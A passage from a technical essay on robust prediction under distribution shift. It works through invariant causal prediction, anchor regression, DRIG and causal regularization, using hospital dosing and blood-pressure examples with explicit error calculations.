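The first case is a direct change to Y. If a new hospital measures the outcome with a different instrument, which adds a constant s to it, and nothing else changes (t = 0), the error is s² + 5 for the causal coefficient and s² + 3.22 for least squares. Both errors grow without limit as s grows, and the causal coefficient's error is always larger by 1.78. Peters and colleagues think that one can often check in an application whether an intervention acts on the outcome. If the sources themselves differ in this way, Bühlmann explains that ICP would typically reject every set of covariates, given enough data, which provides some warning.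 ICP cannot detect a change that occurs only in the target.

A shift in the hidden confounder is more damaging to the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a counterexample in which the causal coefficient is again 1 but the target shifts H. The causal coefficient has a larger error than least squares for every size of the shift. The same happens in the two-source example. Adding u to H moves X by u and Y by 3u, so the error of bX becomes

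(3 − b)²(u² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1.

The error is 4u² + 5 for the causal coefficient and about 1.78u² + 3.22 for least squares, so at u = 10 the errors are 405 and 181. Least squares has the smaller error because a change in H that raises X by one unit raises Y by 3, and the least-squares coefficient of 5/3 is closer to 3 than the causal coefficient is.

This seems a serious problem in intensive care. If H is the severity of illness, hospitals differ both in their prescribing policies, which shift X, and in how sick their patients are, which shifts H. It can also be hard to tell these two kinds of change apart. Christiansen and colleagues point out that when a system contains further hidden variables, an intervention on a covariate may amount to an intervention on H once the system is rewritten in the form their results require.

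The consequences are milder when the assumption of unlimited movement fails. Doses and heart rates have limits, and some covariates may hardly change between hospitals. The guarantee still covers these smaller shifts, but the causal coefficient is more conservative than necessary. If |t| cannot exceed a known limit greater than 1, some value of b between 1 and 5/3 has a smaller worst-case error than either endpoint.

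Even when all three assumptions hold, the source domains must differ enough to determine the causal coefficients. Kostin and colleagues say that real data rarely satisfy such conditions.

### Causal, invariant and robust predictors

A predictor can be causal without being invariant across the sources. Suppose A acted on H instead of X in the two-source example, so that H ← A + noise and X ← H + eX, with the equation for Y as before. The residual of the causal predictor, Y − X, would then have mean −2 in one source and +2 in the other. The coefficient with invariant residuals would be b = 3, because Y − 3X = eY − 2eX, which does not contain H. This predictor would have an error of 5 under any shift in H, but 3 is not the effect of X on Y. Shifting X directly by t would increase the predictor's error by 4t².

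A predictor can also be invariant without being causal. In the blood-pressure example, (X₁ + X₂)/2 uses an effect of Y as well as a cause. Its error is 0.5 in both hospitals, half the error of the dose alone, and it stays at 0.5 however much a new hospital changes its dosing. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if a new domain changes only the equations of a given group of covariates, the mean of Y given a certain set of covariates is the same there as in the sources. It also proves that, under further conditions, no set of covariates that predicts Y better has this property.

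Whether a predictor is robust depends on the target. If the cuffs at a new hospital read 10 units too high, the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 rises from 0.5 to 25.5, while the error of the dose alone stays at 1. If the new hospital's cuffs are accurate, leaving out the cuff reading doubles the error for no benefit. Both predictors are invariant across the two source hospitals, so we cannot determine from the source data which one to use. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that we can test whether a relationship is invariant across the sources, but can only assume that it also holds in the target. Here the assumption is about the cuffs at a hospital that has supplied no data.

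## How a structural model extends protection beyond the sources

So far the two sources have been at t = −1 and t = +1. Now move them to t = 0 and t = 1, leave the equations unchanged, and write R₀(b) and R₁(b) for the errors of the predictor bX in the two sources. The error formula gives

R₀(b) = (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

R₁(b) = R₀(b) + (1 − b)².

The difference between the two errors is (1 − b)², which is also the factor that multiplies t² in a domain with shift t. So for every k ≥ 0,

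R₀(b) + k[R₁(b) − R₀(b)] = R₀(b) + k(1 − b)²,

and the right-hand side is exactly the error of bX in the domain with shift √k.

The left-hand side gives weight 1 − k to the source at 0 and weight k to the source at 1. If k is between 0 and 1, it is the risk of a mixture of the two sources. If k = 100, the weights are −99 and 100. No mixture can have a negative weight, but the left-hand side still equals the error at t = 10. For b = 5/3, the source errors are 3.22 and 3.67, which differ by 0.444, and 3.22 + 100 × 0.444 = 47.67, the error computed earlier for t = 10. The same calculation works for every b, so someone with data only from t = 0 and t = 1 could find the best coefficient for t = 10, which is about 1.02 and has an error of 4.96.

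An impossible mixture can have the same risk as a possible domain because the error of bX depends only on the averages of X², XY and Y². These averages are 2, 4 and 11 in the source at 0, and 3, 5 and 12 in the source at 1. Weighting the two sources by −99 and 100 gives 102, 104 and 111, which are the averages in the target at t = 10. They match because, under the structural equations, a shift of t in X moves both X and Y by t, and so adds t² to all three averages. Without the equations, 102, 104 and 111 would be an extrapolation along a line, and we would have no reason to expect a hospital with those values.

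The identity holds only for a predictor without an intercept. An intercept c would add the term −2c(1 − b)t to the error. This term is proportional to t rather than t², so the signed weights would multiply it by k, when the correct factor is √k. In the example, X and Y have mean zero in the source at t = 0, so leaving out the intercept does not increase the error in that source.

With sources at −1 and +1 the calculation fails for another reason, since the two errors are equal for every b. But we can still recover the error at t = 0 from these sources by separating the mean of the residual Y − bX from its variance. The mean is 1 − b in one source and −(1 − b) in the other, and the variance in each is R₀(b), the error at t = 0. We can then add the squared mean to R₀(b) as many times as we like.

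### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues turn this separation into a general method, *anchor regression*. Write r = Y − bX for the residual, where X can now contain many covariates, and r_A for the best linear prediction of r from the anchor variable A. If A consists of domain labels, r_A is simply the average residual in the source that an observation comes from. After centring all variables to mean zero over the pooled sources, anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

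E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²].

The first term is the residual variation that the anchors do not explain, and the second is γ times the variation they do explain. The user chooses γ ≥ 0.

Three settings of γ give familiar methods. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0, only the variation within sources counts, which is equivalent to subtracting each source's means and regressing what is left. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects with an instrument, a variable that affects X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. Two-stage least squares uses only the part of X and Y that the instrument predicts. In the two-source example, the instrument A predicts a mean of A for both X and Y, so the estimate is 1, the causal coefficient.

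Anchor regression is easy to compute because it is ordinary least squares on transformed data. The transformation multiplies each variable's source means by √γ and leaves the deviations from those means unchanged. With γ = 5, the source means in the example move from ±1 to about ±2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial interventional data. They credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing that the estimators have the same form as the k-class estimators that econometricians introduced in the 1950s. Econometricians wanted better estimates of structural coefficients, whereas anchor regression is meant to predict well in shifted domains.

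### The theorem and its proof

Recall that a target domain has a shift v where the sources have M·A. The theorem says that for every b and every γ,

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ·E[r_A²] = max over v in C(γ) of E_v[(Y − bX)²],

where E_v is the expectation in the domain with shift v, and the robustness set is

C(γ) = { v : vv′ ⪯ γ·M·E[AA′]·M′ }.

The prime denotes a transpose. For symmetric matrices P and Q, P ⪯ Q means that u′Pu ≤ u′Qu for every vector u. The left side of the equation contains only quantities that one can estimate from the sources, while the right side is a worst case over unobserved domains.

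The proof is short, and it shows where each assumption matters.

Start by solving the structural equations. If Id − B is invertible, where Id is the identity matrix, then (X, Y, H) = (Id − B)⁻¹(ε + v). The residual Y − bX is a linear combination of these variables, so there is a vector w with

Y − bX = w′(ε + v).

The vector w depends on b and on the causal effects in B, but not on the domain. In the running example, the entries of w are 1 − b for the noise in X, 1 for the noise in Y and 3 − b for H, as calculated earlier.

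Next, square the residual and take the expectation. The noise ε has mean zero and v is fixed, so the cross term vanishes:

E_v[(Y − bX)²] = E[(w′ε)²] + (w′v)².

Only (w′v)², the squared mean of the residual, depends on the shift. For v in C(γ), applying the definition of ⪯ with u = w gives

(w′v)² = w′vv′w ≤ γ·w′M·E[AA′]·M′w = γ·E[(w′MA)²].

This bound is attained. Write Σ for M·E[AA′]·M′ and take v = √γ·Σw / √(w′Σw). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this v belongs to C(γ), and its squared mean shift is γ·w′Σw. (If w′Σw is zero, no shift in the set moves the residual at all.)

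In the sources, v = MA, so the residual is w′ε + w′MA. Since ε is independent of A, the anchors explain w′MA and leave w′ε unexplained. So E[(w′MA)²] is the anchor term E[r_A²], and E[(w′ε)²] is the other term of the objective, which completes the proof.

The proof relies mainly on linearity, which makes the mean of the residual proportional to the size of the shift. A small difference in that mean among the sources therefore implies a large one far away. The proof also needs the noise to have the same variances and covariances in the target as in the sources. It does not need normal distributions, and it allows the causal effects to form feedback loops. The user does not have to know B, M or the hidden variables, because the objective does not contain them.

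The equality holds for every linear predictor, so it also gives the worst-case error of a predictor fitted by another method. Rothenhäusler and colleagues extend it to random shifts that are independent of the noise by replacing vv′ with E[vv′]. The result then covers a hospital whose doctors differ widely in their dosing, as well as one where they all prescribe more.

All of this assumes that we know the source distributions exactly. When there are more covariates than observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the coefficients. They show that estimation adds a worst-case error of order at most s(log d + log m)/n, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients, d the number of covariates, m the number of sources and n the number of observations in the smallest source. The bound assumes normal noise and a standard condition on the covariates. Because n comes from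 the smallest source, a single small hospital can limit how well we can estimate the objective, however much data the others supply.

### What M and γ determine

The matrix M determines the directions of the shifts in C(γ). If a vector u has u′M = 0, the condition on vv′ forces u′v to be zero, so every v in the set is a combination of the columns of M. The theorem gives no protection against shifts outside these directions at any γ.

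Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two covariates and a hidden confounder. In one version, a single anchor moves the first covariate by 1 and the confounder by 2. The set then contains only shifts in that proportion, which form a line segment that gets longer as γ grows. In the other version, a second anchor moves the first covariate alone. The set is then an ellipse, which grows with γ and eventually contains every combination of shifts in the two variables. The first version is like having data from two hospitals, where the one with sicker patients also prescribes more. We can then prepare only for hospitals where severity and prescribing shift together in the same proportion. The second is like having data from several hospitals where severity and prescribing vary separately.

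The longest shift that C(γ) contains in any direction is proportional to √γ, so doubling the reach requires four times the γ. The reach is measured relative to the spread of the sources. For sources at −1 and +1, C(γ) contains all shifts of X with |t| ≤ √γ, so the target at t = 10 needs γ = 100. If the sources are at 0 and 1 instead, each lies 0.5 from their centre. The target lies 9.5 from the centre, which is 19 times as far, so it needs γ = 361. Choosing γ when the target is unknown is a separate problem.

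The spread also depends on how many observations each source supplies, because E[AA′] is an average over the pooled data. A hospital with 1% of the patients contributes little to that average, even if it is the only one with an unusual prescribing policy. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise weighting the sources equally when their sizes are very unequal.

### From least squares to the causal coefficient

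In the example with sources at ±1, the anchor objective is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (γ + 1)(b − 1) = 3 − b, and hence

b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2).

The coefficient falls from 2 at γ = 0 to 5/3 at γ = 1 and approaches 1 as γ grows. The table gives the error of several of these predictors in domains with different shifts.

| γ | b | Error at shift t | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
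|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 + t² | 3.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 103 |
| 1 (least squares) | 5/3 | 3.22 + 0.444t² | 3.22 | 3.67 | 7.22 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 9/7 | 4.02 + 0.082t² | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.76 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 52/51 | 4.92 + 0.0004t² | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.93 | 4.96 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The theorem's guarantee for the predictor with γ = 5 covers only |t| up to √5, or about 2.24. At that shift its error is 4.43, and no other coefficient has a smaller worst-case error over that range. At t = 10, far outside the range, its error of 12.2 is still about a quarter of the error of least squares. Moving the coefficient from 5/3 to 9/7 reduces the factor that multiplies t² from 0.444 to 0.082, which helps at every distance.

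The causal coefficient has a smaller error than least squares once |t| exceeds 2, but it has a smaller error than the predictor with γ = 5 only once |t| exceeds 3.46. In general, this second crossing point is √(2γ + 2), which is always beyond the guaranteed range of √γ. Least squares does better than the predictor with γ = 5 only when |t| is below 1.48. For shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, the predictor with γ = 5 is therefore better than both standard choices. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the same point with a shift of 1.8, where the best coefficient lies between the causal one and least squares.

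The smallest achievable worst-case error over |t| ≤ √γ is 5 − 4/(γ + 2), which rises from 3 at γ = 0 toward 5 as γ grows. In this example, the error therefore stays bounded as protection extends to a wider range of t, but this is not always so.

### When the error stays bounded

As γ grows, the worst-case error of a given predictor grows with it unless the anchor term E[r_A²] is zero. So the smallest worst-case error stays bounded exactly when some b makes the anchor term zero, which means that the residual is uncorrelated with A. The coefficients then have to solve the linear equations

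Cov(A, X)·b = Cov(A, Y).

There is one equation for each anchor and one unknown for each covariate. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the existence of a solution the *projectability condition*, which is testable on the source data. If there are at least as many covariates as anchors and Cov(A, X) has full rank, a solution exists. Any solution has constant error under shifts in the directions of M, by the previous section's result on uncorrelated residuals.

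With more anchors than covariates, the equations can contradict each other. Suppose that four hospitals have every combination of a high or low dosing policy and sicker or healthier patients. In the running example, this means adding A₁ = ±1 to X and, independently, A₂ = ±1 to H. A shift in X moves the residual by (1 − b) times its size, and a shift in H moves it by (3 − b) times its size. No b makes both factors zero. The anchor objective is

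(1 + γ)[(1 − b)² + (3 − b)²] + 1,

which is smallest at b = 2 for every γ. Its value there is 3 + 2γ, or 203 at γ = 100. The theorem still holds, and b = 2 is still the best choice, since the causal coefficient has a worst case of 405. But the guarantee is now only that nothing else does better, and an error of 203 is hardly useful for predicting anything.

Another covariate can solve this problem. Let Z = H + eZ be a laboratory value that reflects severity, with independent noise of variance 1. The predictor X + 2Z has the residual eY − 2eZ, which contains neither X nor H, so its error is 5 under any shift in dosing, severity or both. In practice, protection thus depends on whether we have measured enough variables that respond to whatever differs among the sources.

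The same condition determines what happens when an anchor acts on the outcome or on a hidden confounder. Anchor regression allows both, although either violates the assumptions for an instrument. If A acts only on H in the running example, the coefficient is (3γ + 4)/(γ + 2). As γ grows, this approaches 3, the coefficient whose residuals are then invariant. At γ = 5, its error under a shift of u in H is 4.02 + 0.082u², the same formula as before. At u = 10 the error is therefore 12.2, compared with 405 for the causal coefficient.

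Suppose instead that A acts directly on Y. In the blood-pressure example, let two hospitals have the same dosing policy but differ in their use of a second, unrecorded drug that raises or lowers blood pressure by A. If the dose is the only covariate, it does not respond to A, so the mean of the residual is A whatever the coefficient is. The anchor term is therefore 1 for every predictor, and the worst-case error always grows with γ. If the cuff reading is also available, it responds to the second drug exactly as the true blood pressure does. As γ grows, the solution approaches using the cuff reading alone, with coefficient 1, and the error of that predictor is 1 under any such shift. The stable predictor is now an effect of Y, and the dose, which is a cause of Y, gets a coefficient of zero.

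When there are fewer anchors than covariates, many coefficient vectors make the anchor term zero. As γ grows, anchor regression approaches the one with the smallest error on the sources. In the original blood-pressure example, where only dosing differs between the two hospitals, the anchor term is zero when b₁ + b₂ = 1, where b₁ is the coefficient for the dose and b₂ is the coefficient for the cuff reading. Among these solutions, b₁ = b₂ = 1/2 has the smallest error, which gives the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 from the previous section. This is also the least-squares solution here, so anchor regression returns it at every γ.

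Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this *anchor stability*. They show that if the solutions at γ = 0 and in the limit of large γ agree, all the solutions in between agree too. If the projectability condition also holds, the error is constant under shifts in the directions of M, and refitting by least squares in a shifted domain gives the same coefficients. They also prove that stable coefficients are causal effects, but only if an anchor acts directly on every covariate and no effects cancel exactly. In the blood-pressure example, no anchor acts directly on the cuff reading, and the coefficient of the dose is one half although its true effect is 1. A predictor that does not change with γ is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than of causation.

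### Using differences in variance

Anchor regression detects shifts only through differences in means. Suppose two hospitals prescribe the same average dose, but the policy at the second varies from doctor to doctor. In the running example, the first source has t = 0 for everyone, while the second draws a new t for each patient from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of the residual is zero in both sources, so the anchor term vanishes for every b and anchor regression returns the pooled least-squares coefficient of 1.8 at every γ. But the error in the second source is R₀(b) + (1 − b)², the same as if t were 1 for everyone, so the signed combination from the start of this section works as well as before.

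Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, build a method on this observation, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimizes

R₀(b) + γ·Σₑ ωₑ[Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)],

where source 0 is a *reference domain* and the weights ωₑ are non-negative and sum to one. With two sources this is the expression R₀ + k(R₁ − R₀) with k = γω₁. At γ = 0 the method is least squares on the reference domain alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on all sources together. With equal weights on the two hospitals just described, γ = 200 gives k = 100 and a coefficient of about 1.02. This predictor has the protection we wanted at t = 10, although it learned from two hospitals with the same average dose.

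The guarantee has the same logic as the theorem for anchor regression. Shen and colleagues write the model for the observed variables only, and absorb the hidden confounders into the noise. The noise may have a different distribution in each source, with different means, variances and correlations, as long as the causal effects among the observed variables stay the same. Let Sₑ be the matrix of second moments of the noise in source e, that is, the averages of all squares and products of its components. DRIG minimizes the worst-case error over all targets whose noise v satisfies

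E[vv′] ⪯ S₀ + γ·Σₑ ωₑ(Sₑ − S₀).

Here v is all the noise in the target, whereas in anchor regression it was added to the usual noise. The residual is again linear in v, so its mean square is largest when E[vv′] equals the upper bound.

DRIG can protect against a much larger set of shifts than anchor regression. In one of the paper's examples, the reference domain has no shift, and the second source shifts X by a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The mean square of this shift is 1.25, but the squared mean is only 0.25. With γ = 5 and equal weights, DRIG protects against any independent shift of X with a mean square of up to 3.125. The corresponding formula for anchor regression gives 1.125, because γ multiplies only the part that comes from the mean. The difference is greater with many variables, because the means of two sources differ along a single direction, while their variances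 can differ in every direction. If every linear combination of the variables has a higher variance in the second source than in the reference domain, two sources are enough for DRIG to protect against shifts in any direction.

Shen and colleagues show that if one source has larger second moments than all the others, in the sense of ⪯, group DRO protects against noise up to the level of that source. With sources at 0 and 1, this is the guarantee for k = 1.

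### The need for a reference domain

DRIG requires S₀ ⪯ Sₑ for every source e, so the reference domain must have the smallest second moments in every direction. One can check this in the data, because it is equivalent to the same condition on the second moments of X and Y. The condition is natural in an experiment with a control group, such as cells that received no intervention. Hospitals rarely provide such a reference, since each has its own policies, and one may have more varied dosing while another has more varied patients. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition that replaces the single reference with a group of sources with small interventions.

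Even when the condition holds, the reference domain may be uninformative. The sources at −1 and +1 have identical second moments, so they satisfy the condition with equality, and either can serve as the reference. But their errors are also identical, so the penalty is zero and DRIG returns b = 5/3 for every γ. Anchor regression recovers the causal coefficient from the same data. Shen and colleagues show that DRIG's set contains that of anchor regression, and that the two methods coincide when the sources differ only in their means, but both results assume a reference domain with no shift of its own. Without such a domain, neither method is uniformly better, because anchor regression compares the means of the residuals while DRIG compares their mean squares.

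The error can also keep growing under DRIG. In a second example by Shen and colleagues, Y is 2X plus noise, and the second source has random shifts in both X and Y. Their mean squares are 1.25 and 0.06, and the mean of their product is 0.15. The difference between the source errors is then

1.25(2 − b)² + 0.30(2 − b) + 0.06 = 1.25(b − 2.12)² + 0.042.

As γ grows, b moves from least squares towards 2.12 rather than the causal value of 2. At 2.12, the slope of the error with respect to b is the same in both sources, and this gradient invariance gives the method its name. The errors themselves still differ by 0.042. In a domain where the mean square of the interventions is k times that in the second source, the error is 0.042k above its reference value, compared with 0.06k for the causal coefficient. This growth may be harmless for moderate k, but no choice of b can remove it, because X does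 not fully predict the shift in Y.

### A guarantee from second moments alone

The proofs so far have used the structural equations to work out the error in the target. But a linear predictor's error depends only on the second moments of X and Y, so one can also state the guarantee directly in terms of these moments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) does this for two sources. It assumes only that the second moments are finite, and needs no causal model or reference domain. The relation between X and Y may be non-linear, and the two sources may have different causal structures. In one of the paper's simulations, a covariate is an effect of Y in the first source and a cause of Y in the second.

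Their method, *causal regularization*, starts from the difference between the two source errors. This difference is a quadratic function of the coefficients. Let β* be a point where its slope is zero, and let G be the difference between the second-moment matrices of the covariates. The method minimizes half the sum of the source errors plus γ/2 times

(b − β*)′|G|(b − β*),

where |G| is G with its negative eigenvalues made positive. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case error over all distributions whose second moments are at most the average of the two sources' plus γ/2 times a matrix built from |G| and β*. The minimizer has a closed formula. Their γ starts from a different point: pooled least squares is γ = 0 here, whereas it is γ = 1 in anchor regression and DRIG. With sources at t = 0 and t = 1, the objective is R₀ + k(R₁ − R₀) with k = (1 + γ)/2, so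 all the earlier results for that case carry over.

The absolute value matters when neither source can be the reference. Suppose that, in the blood-pressure example, doses vary more at the first hospital and cuffs are less accurate at the second, each with an extra variance of 1. The difference between the errors is then (1 − b₁ − b₂)² − b₂². Its slope is zero only at the causal coefficients, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, but this point is a saddle, so minimizing the difference would not lead there. Replacing G with |G| makes the point a minimum, and the predictor moves towards it as γ grows. In a similar simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, causal regularization approached the causal coefficients and anchor regression did not. With two sources, anchor regression has only one equation, which sets the mean residuals equal, and this cannot determine two coefficients.

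This generality has drawbacks. When G has both positive and negative eigenvalues, |G| depends on the units of the covariates, so recording a dose in micrograms instead of milligrams changes the set of protected distributions and the predictor at intermediate values of γ. There may also be no point with zero slope, for example when the sources differ in Y but not in the covariates. In that case, Berarducci and colleagues propose adding transformed covariates and assume that the mean of Y given the enlarged set is the same function in both sources. This is the kind of invariance assumption that the method otherwise avoids.

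The robustness set can leave out one of the sources. At b = β* the penalty is zero, so the guarantee bounds the error of β* by the average of its two source errors. If those errors are unequal, the source with the larger error exceeds this average and lies outside the set for every γ. This happens in the second example by Shen and colleagues, where the errors at 2.12 differ by 0.042. DRIG includes the growth in error in its worst case, while causal regularization subtracts it. The causal regularization bound therefore stays flat as γ grows and does not cover the domains in which the error would rise.

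Berarducci and colleagues treat causality as an additional property. As γ grows, their predictor's coefficients converge to the causal ones if G is invertible, the mean of Y given its causes is the same linear function in every domain, and the average product of the causal residual with each covariate does not change between domains. If the second source also shifts Y directly, the limit can be quite different. In one simulation, the causal coefficients are 1 and 0, but the estimated limit is 0.44 and −0.92, because the second covariate is an effect of Y and shifts with it.

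Someone who uses the guarantee without a causal model still has to decide whether a real target could have the second moments in question. These include the products of the covariates with the outcome, which are unknown until outcomes from the target arrive. In the running example, the structural equations settle this for any change in dosing policy, because a change of any size adds equal amounts to the averages of X², XY and Y². If we know only that two hospitals have different second moments, we can extend the line through them just as far, but we cannot say which changes at a third hospital would keep it on that line.

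## Familiar and unfamiliar directions of shift

Two hospitals with different dosing policies are enough to prepare for any change in the dose when there is only one covariate. With several covariates, a new hospital may change something that was the same in every source. Kostin and colleagues work out which shifts the sources prepare us for, and the best any method can do under the others.

In their model, the covariates X and the outcome Y in each domain satisfy

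X = d + η

Y = β·X + ξ.

The vector d is the total displacement of the covariates in that domain, after any outside change has propagated through them. The vector β contains the causal coefficients. The noise terms η and ξ have the same distribution in every domain, and they can be correlated with each other, which allows for hidden confounders. Outside changes act only on the covariates, so the model is narrower than that of anchor regression. One source domain is a reference with d = 0.

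In source e, let d have mean μₑ and covariance matrix Vₑ. The *familiar directions* are all the vectors in the span of the columns of

Σₑ (Vₑ + μₑμₑ′),

where the sum runs over the sources. A direction is familiar if we can build it from the mean shifts of the sources and the directions in which some source has extra variance. A direction is unfamiliar if it is at right angles to all of the familiar ones. Many shifts have a component of each kind.

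A direction can be familiar regardless of how far the shift goes. If the sources differ in the dose by one unit, a dose shift of ten units is still in a familiar direction. The number of sources can limit how many directions are familiar. Seven hospitals that differ only in their averages provide at most six familiar directions, because one of them is the reference, so with fifteen covariates at least nine dimensions remain unfamiliar. As with DRIG, differences in variance can make more directions familiar. One hospital where every covariate has extra, independent variation makes all directions familiar.

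Whether a shift is familiar also depends on how a change in one variable propagates to others. Suppose each extra unit of a drug raises the heart rate by half a unit. Hospitals with different dosing policies then differ along the direction (1, ½), where the first entry is the dose and the second is the heart rate. A new hospital might raise the dose by one unit while something else holds the heart rate constant. Its shift is (1, 0), which is the sum of a familiar part, (0.8, 0.4), and an unfamiliar part, (0.2, −0.4).

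If every source is shifted, Kostin and colleagues pick one as the reference, preferably the one whose covariates vary least, and measure the other sources and the target relative to it. For two sources at −1 and +1, the familiar direction is the line between them, whichever one is the reference.

### Robustness without the causal coefficients

An example with two covariates shows what the sources can determine. Let

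X₁ ← A + H + e₁

X₂ ← H + e₂

Y ← X₁ + 2H + eY,

where A is −1 in one source and +1 in the other, and the remaining terms on the right are independent standard normal variables. As before, X₁ could be a dose and H the severity of the illness. X₂ is a laboratory value that reflects severity. No source shifts X₂, so the only familiar direction is (1, 0).

With unlimited γ, anchor regression requires the residual to be uncorrelated with A, which gives b₁ = 1 and leaves b₂ free. When b₁ = 1, the error on the sources is (2 − b₂)² + b₂² + 1, which is smallest at b₂ = 1. Anchor regression therefore returns the coefficients (1, 1), with an error of 3, whereas the causal coefficients (1, 0) have an error of 5. The laboratory value has no effect on Y in this model, but anchor regression uses it because it carries information about H.

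The sources cannot rule out that the laboratory value does have an effect. For any number a, consider the alternative equation

Y ← X₁ + aX₂ + (2 − a)H − a·e₂ + eY.

Substituting X₂ = H + e₂ gives X₁ + 2H + eY again, so each patient in both sources has the same value of Y as before. But in this model the causal coefficient of X₂ is a, and e₂ is a second hidden confounder that affects both X₂ and Y. The two models produce identical source data, however much we collect, and differ only in what they predict if something outside the system moves X₂.

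For shifts of X₁, this ambiguity does no harm. The predictor that minimizes the worst-case error over |t| ≤ √γ, where t is the shift of X₁, has the coefficients

b₁ = 1 + 2/(2γ + 3) and b₂ = 1 − 1/(2γ + 3).

Neither formula contains a. At γ = 1 they give the least-squares coefficients, (1.4, 0.8), and as γ grows they approach (1, 1).

Kostin and colleagues prove this in general (Proposition 1). The sources determine the causal coefficients only along the familiar directions, but they determine the robust predictor completely if the target shifts only in those directions.

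As in the proof for anchor regression, a shift d raises the error of a predictor b above its error in the reference domain by the average of ((β − b)·d)². If d lies in the familiar span, the only part of β that affects (β − b)·d is the part inside the span. We can determine that part from the sources, because the average of XY in source e exceeds its average in the reference domain by (Vₑ + μₑμₑ′)β. We can therefore compute the worst-case error of every b from the sources and choose the b that minimizes it.

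This explains why a method can give a guarantee for distant targets without finding the causal effects. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, write that the linear guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG cover shifts along the directions learned from the sources, but that recovering the causal predictor takes further conditions. If the sources vary in every direction, the causal coefficients are also identifiable.

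### Shifts that the sources never contained

Now suppose that the new hospital shifts X₂ by s, perhaps because its laboratory uses a different instrument. Write t for the shift of X₁, as before. In the model with causal coefficient a, the predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the error

[(1 − b₁)t + (a − b₂)s]² + (3 − b₁ − b₂)² + (1 − b₁)² + b₂² + 1.

In the original model, a = 0, and the predictor (1, 1) has an error of 3 for any shift of X₁ alone and 3 + s² for a shift of X₂ alone. Least squares has errors of 2.44 + 0.16t² and 2.44 + 0.64s² for the same shifts. The table also includes the model with a = 1.

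| Predictor | Sources | X₁ shifted by 10 | X₂ shifted by 10, a = 0 | X₂ shifted by 10, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1.4, 0.8) | 2.6 | 18.4 | 66.4 | 6.4 |
| Anchor regression, unlimited γ (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 103 | 3 |
| X₁ alone (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 |

If a = 0, anchor regression does worse than least squares for every shift of X₂, including small ones. Least squares uses both the dose (X₁) and the laboratory value (X₂) as indicators of severity. To protect against changes in dosing, anchor regression doesn't use the dose this way, which lowers the dose's coefficient from 1.4 to 1. It relies more on the laboratory value, whose coefficient rises from 0.8 to 1, and is therefore more sensitive to shifts of X₂.

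If a = 1, the order changes. The substance that the laboratory measures now affects the outcome. When a new hospital raises the substance's level by s, the outcome also rises by s, and (1, 1) captures this rise exactly. The predictor (1, 0) does not account for it, so its error is 5 + s².

No algorithm can determine from the sources which of these two predictors to use, because the source distributions are identical in the two models. Cross-validation doesn't help, even if it leaves out a whole source at a time, because the left-out source doesn't shift X₂ either. A compromise is the predictor (1, ½), which has an error of 28.5 in both models when s = 10, the smallest worst-case error of any predictor with b₁ = 1. That is much better than 103 or 105, but much worse than the 3 or 5 we could get if we knew a.

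A related problem arises when a method looks for a subspace of the covariates (a set of linear combinations of them) that has a stable relationship to the outcome. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures how much this relationship changes between domains, and shows that this measure can identify the stable subspace only if no other subspace of the same dimension also shows zero change. Its rank condition requires that each spurious component be exposed by some difference between domains. In the example, the sources would have to differ in X₂.

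Even a small difference would settle the question if we had unlimited data. Suppose that further hospitals shift X₂ by ±0.1, independently of their dosing policies. This makes the direction (0, 1) familiar, and anchor regression with unlimited γ returns (1, 0) if a = 0 and (1, 1) if a = 1. But γ measures shifts relative to the spread among the sources, so protecting against a shift of 10 along X₂ requires γ = 10,000. With finite data, we would also have to estimate the effect of a small difference and extrapolate it a hundredfold. A hospital with a large difference in X₂ would be much more useful. Kostin and colleagues suggest that their framework could help choose the next experiment by identifying the most dangerous shift for the current predictor.

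An assumption about the noise can sometimes replace such data. Yang and colleagues assume that the noise in the equation for Y is independent of the causal prediction, the value that the causal function gives for a patient. The causal predictor then has the same mean squared error among patients with low predictions as among patients with high ones. Their method reweights patients by predicted value to create synthetic domains from a single real one, and penalizes differences in error between these domains. With an additional orthogonality condition, this identifies the causal function from one distribution.

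The method allows hidden confounders as long as the noise remains independent of the causal prediction. In the example, this assumption fails if a = 0, because the causal prediction is X₁, the noise is 2H + eY, and both contain H. It also fails if a = 1, so an assumption of this kind cannot distinguish the two models here.

### The best achievable risk

Every number a is compatible with the sources, and for any b₂, an a far enough from b₂ makes the error under a shift of X₂ as large as we like. We therefore need some limit on a to bound this error.

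Kostin and colleagues assume that the vector of causal coefficients has a length of at most C, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. The sources determine the familiar part of this vector, which we can call β_F. The unfamiliar part then has a length of at most

c = √(C² − |β_F|²).

In the example β_F is (1, 0). If we choose C = √2, then c = 1, and a lies between −1 and 1.

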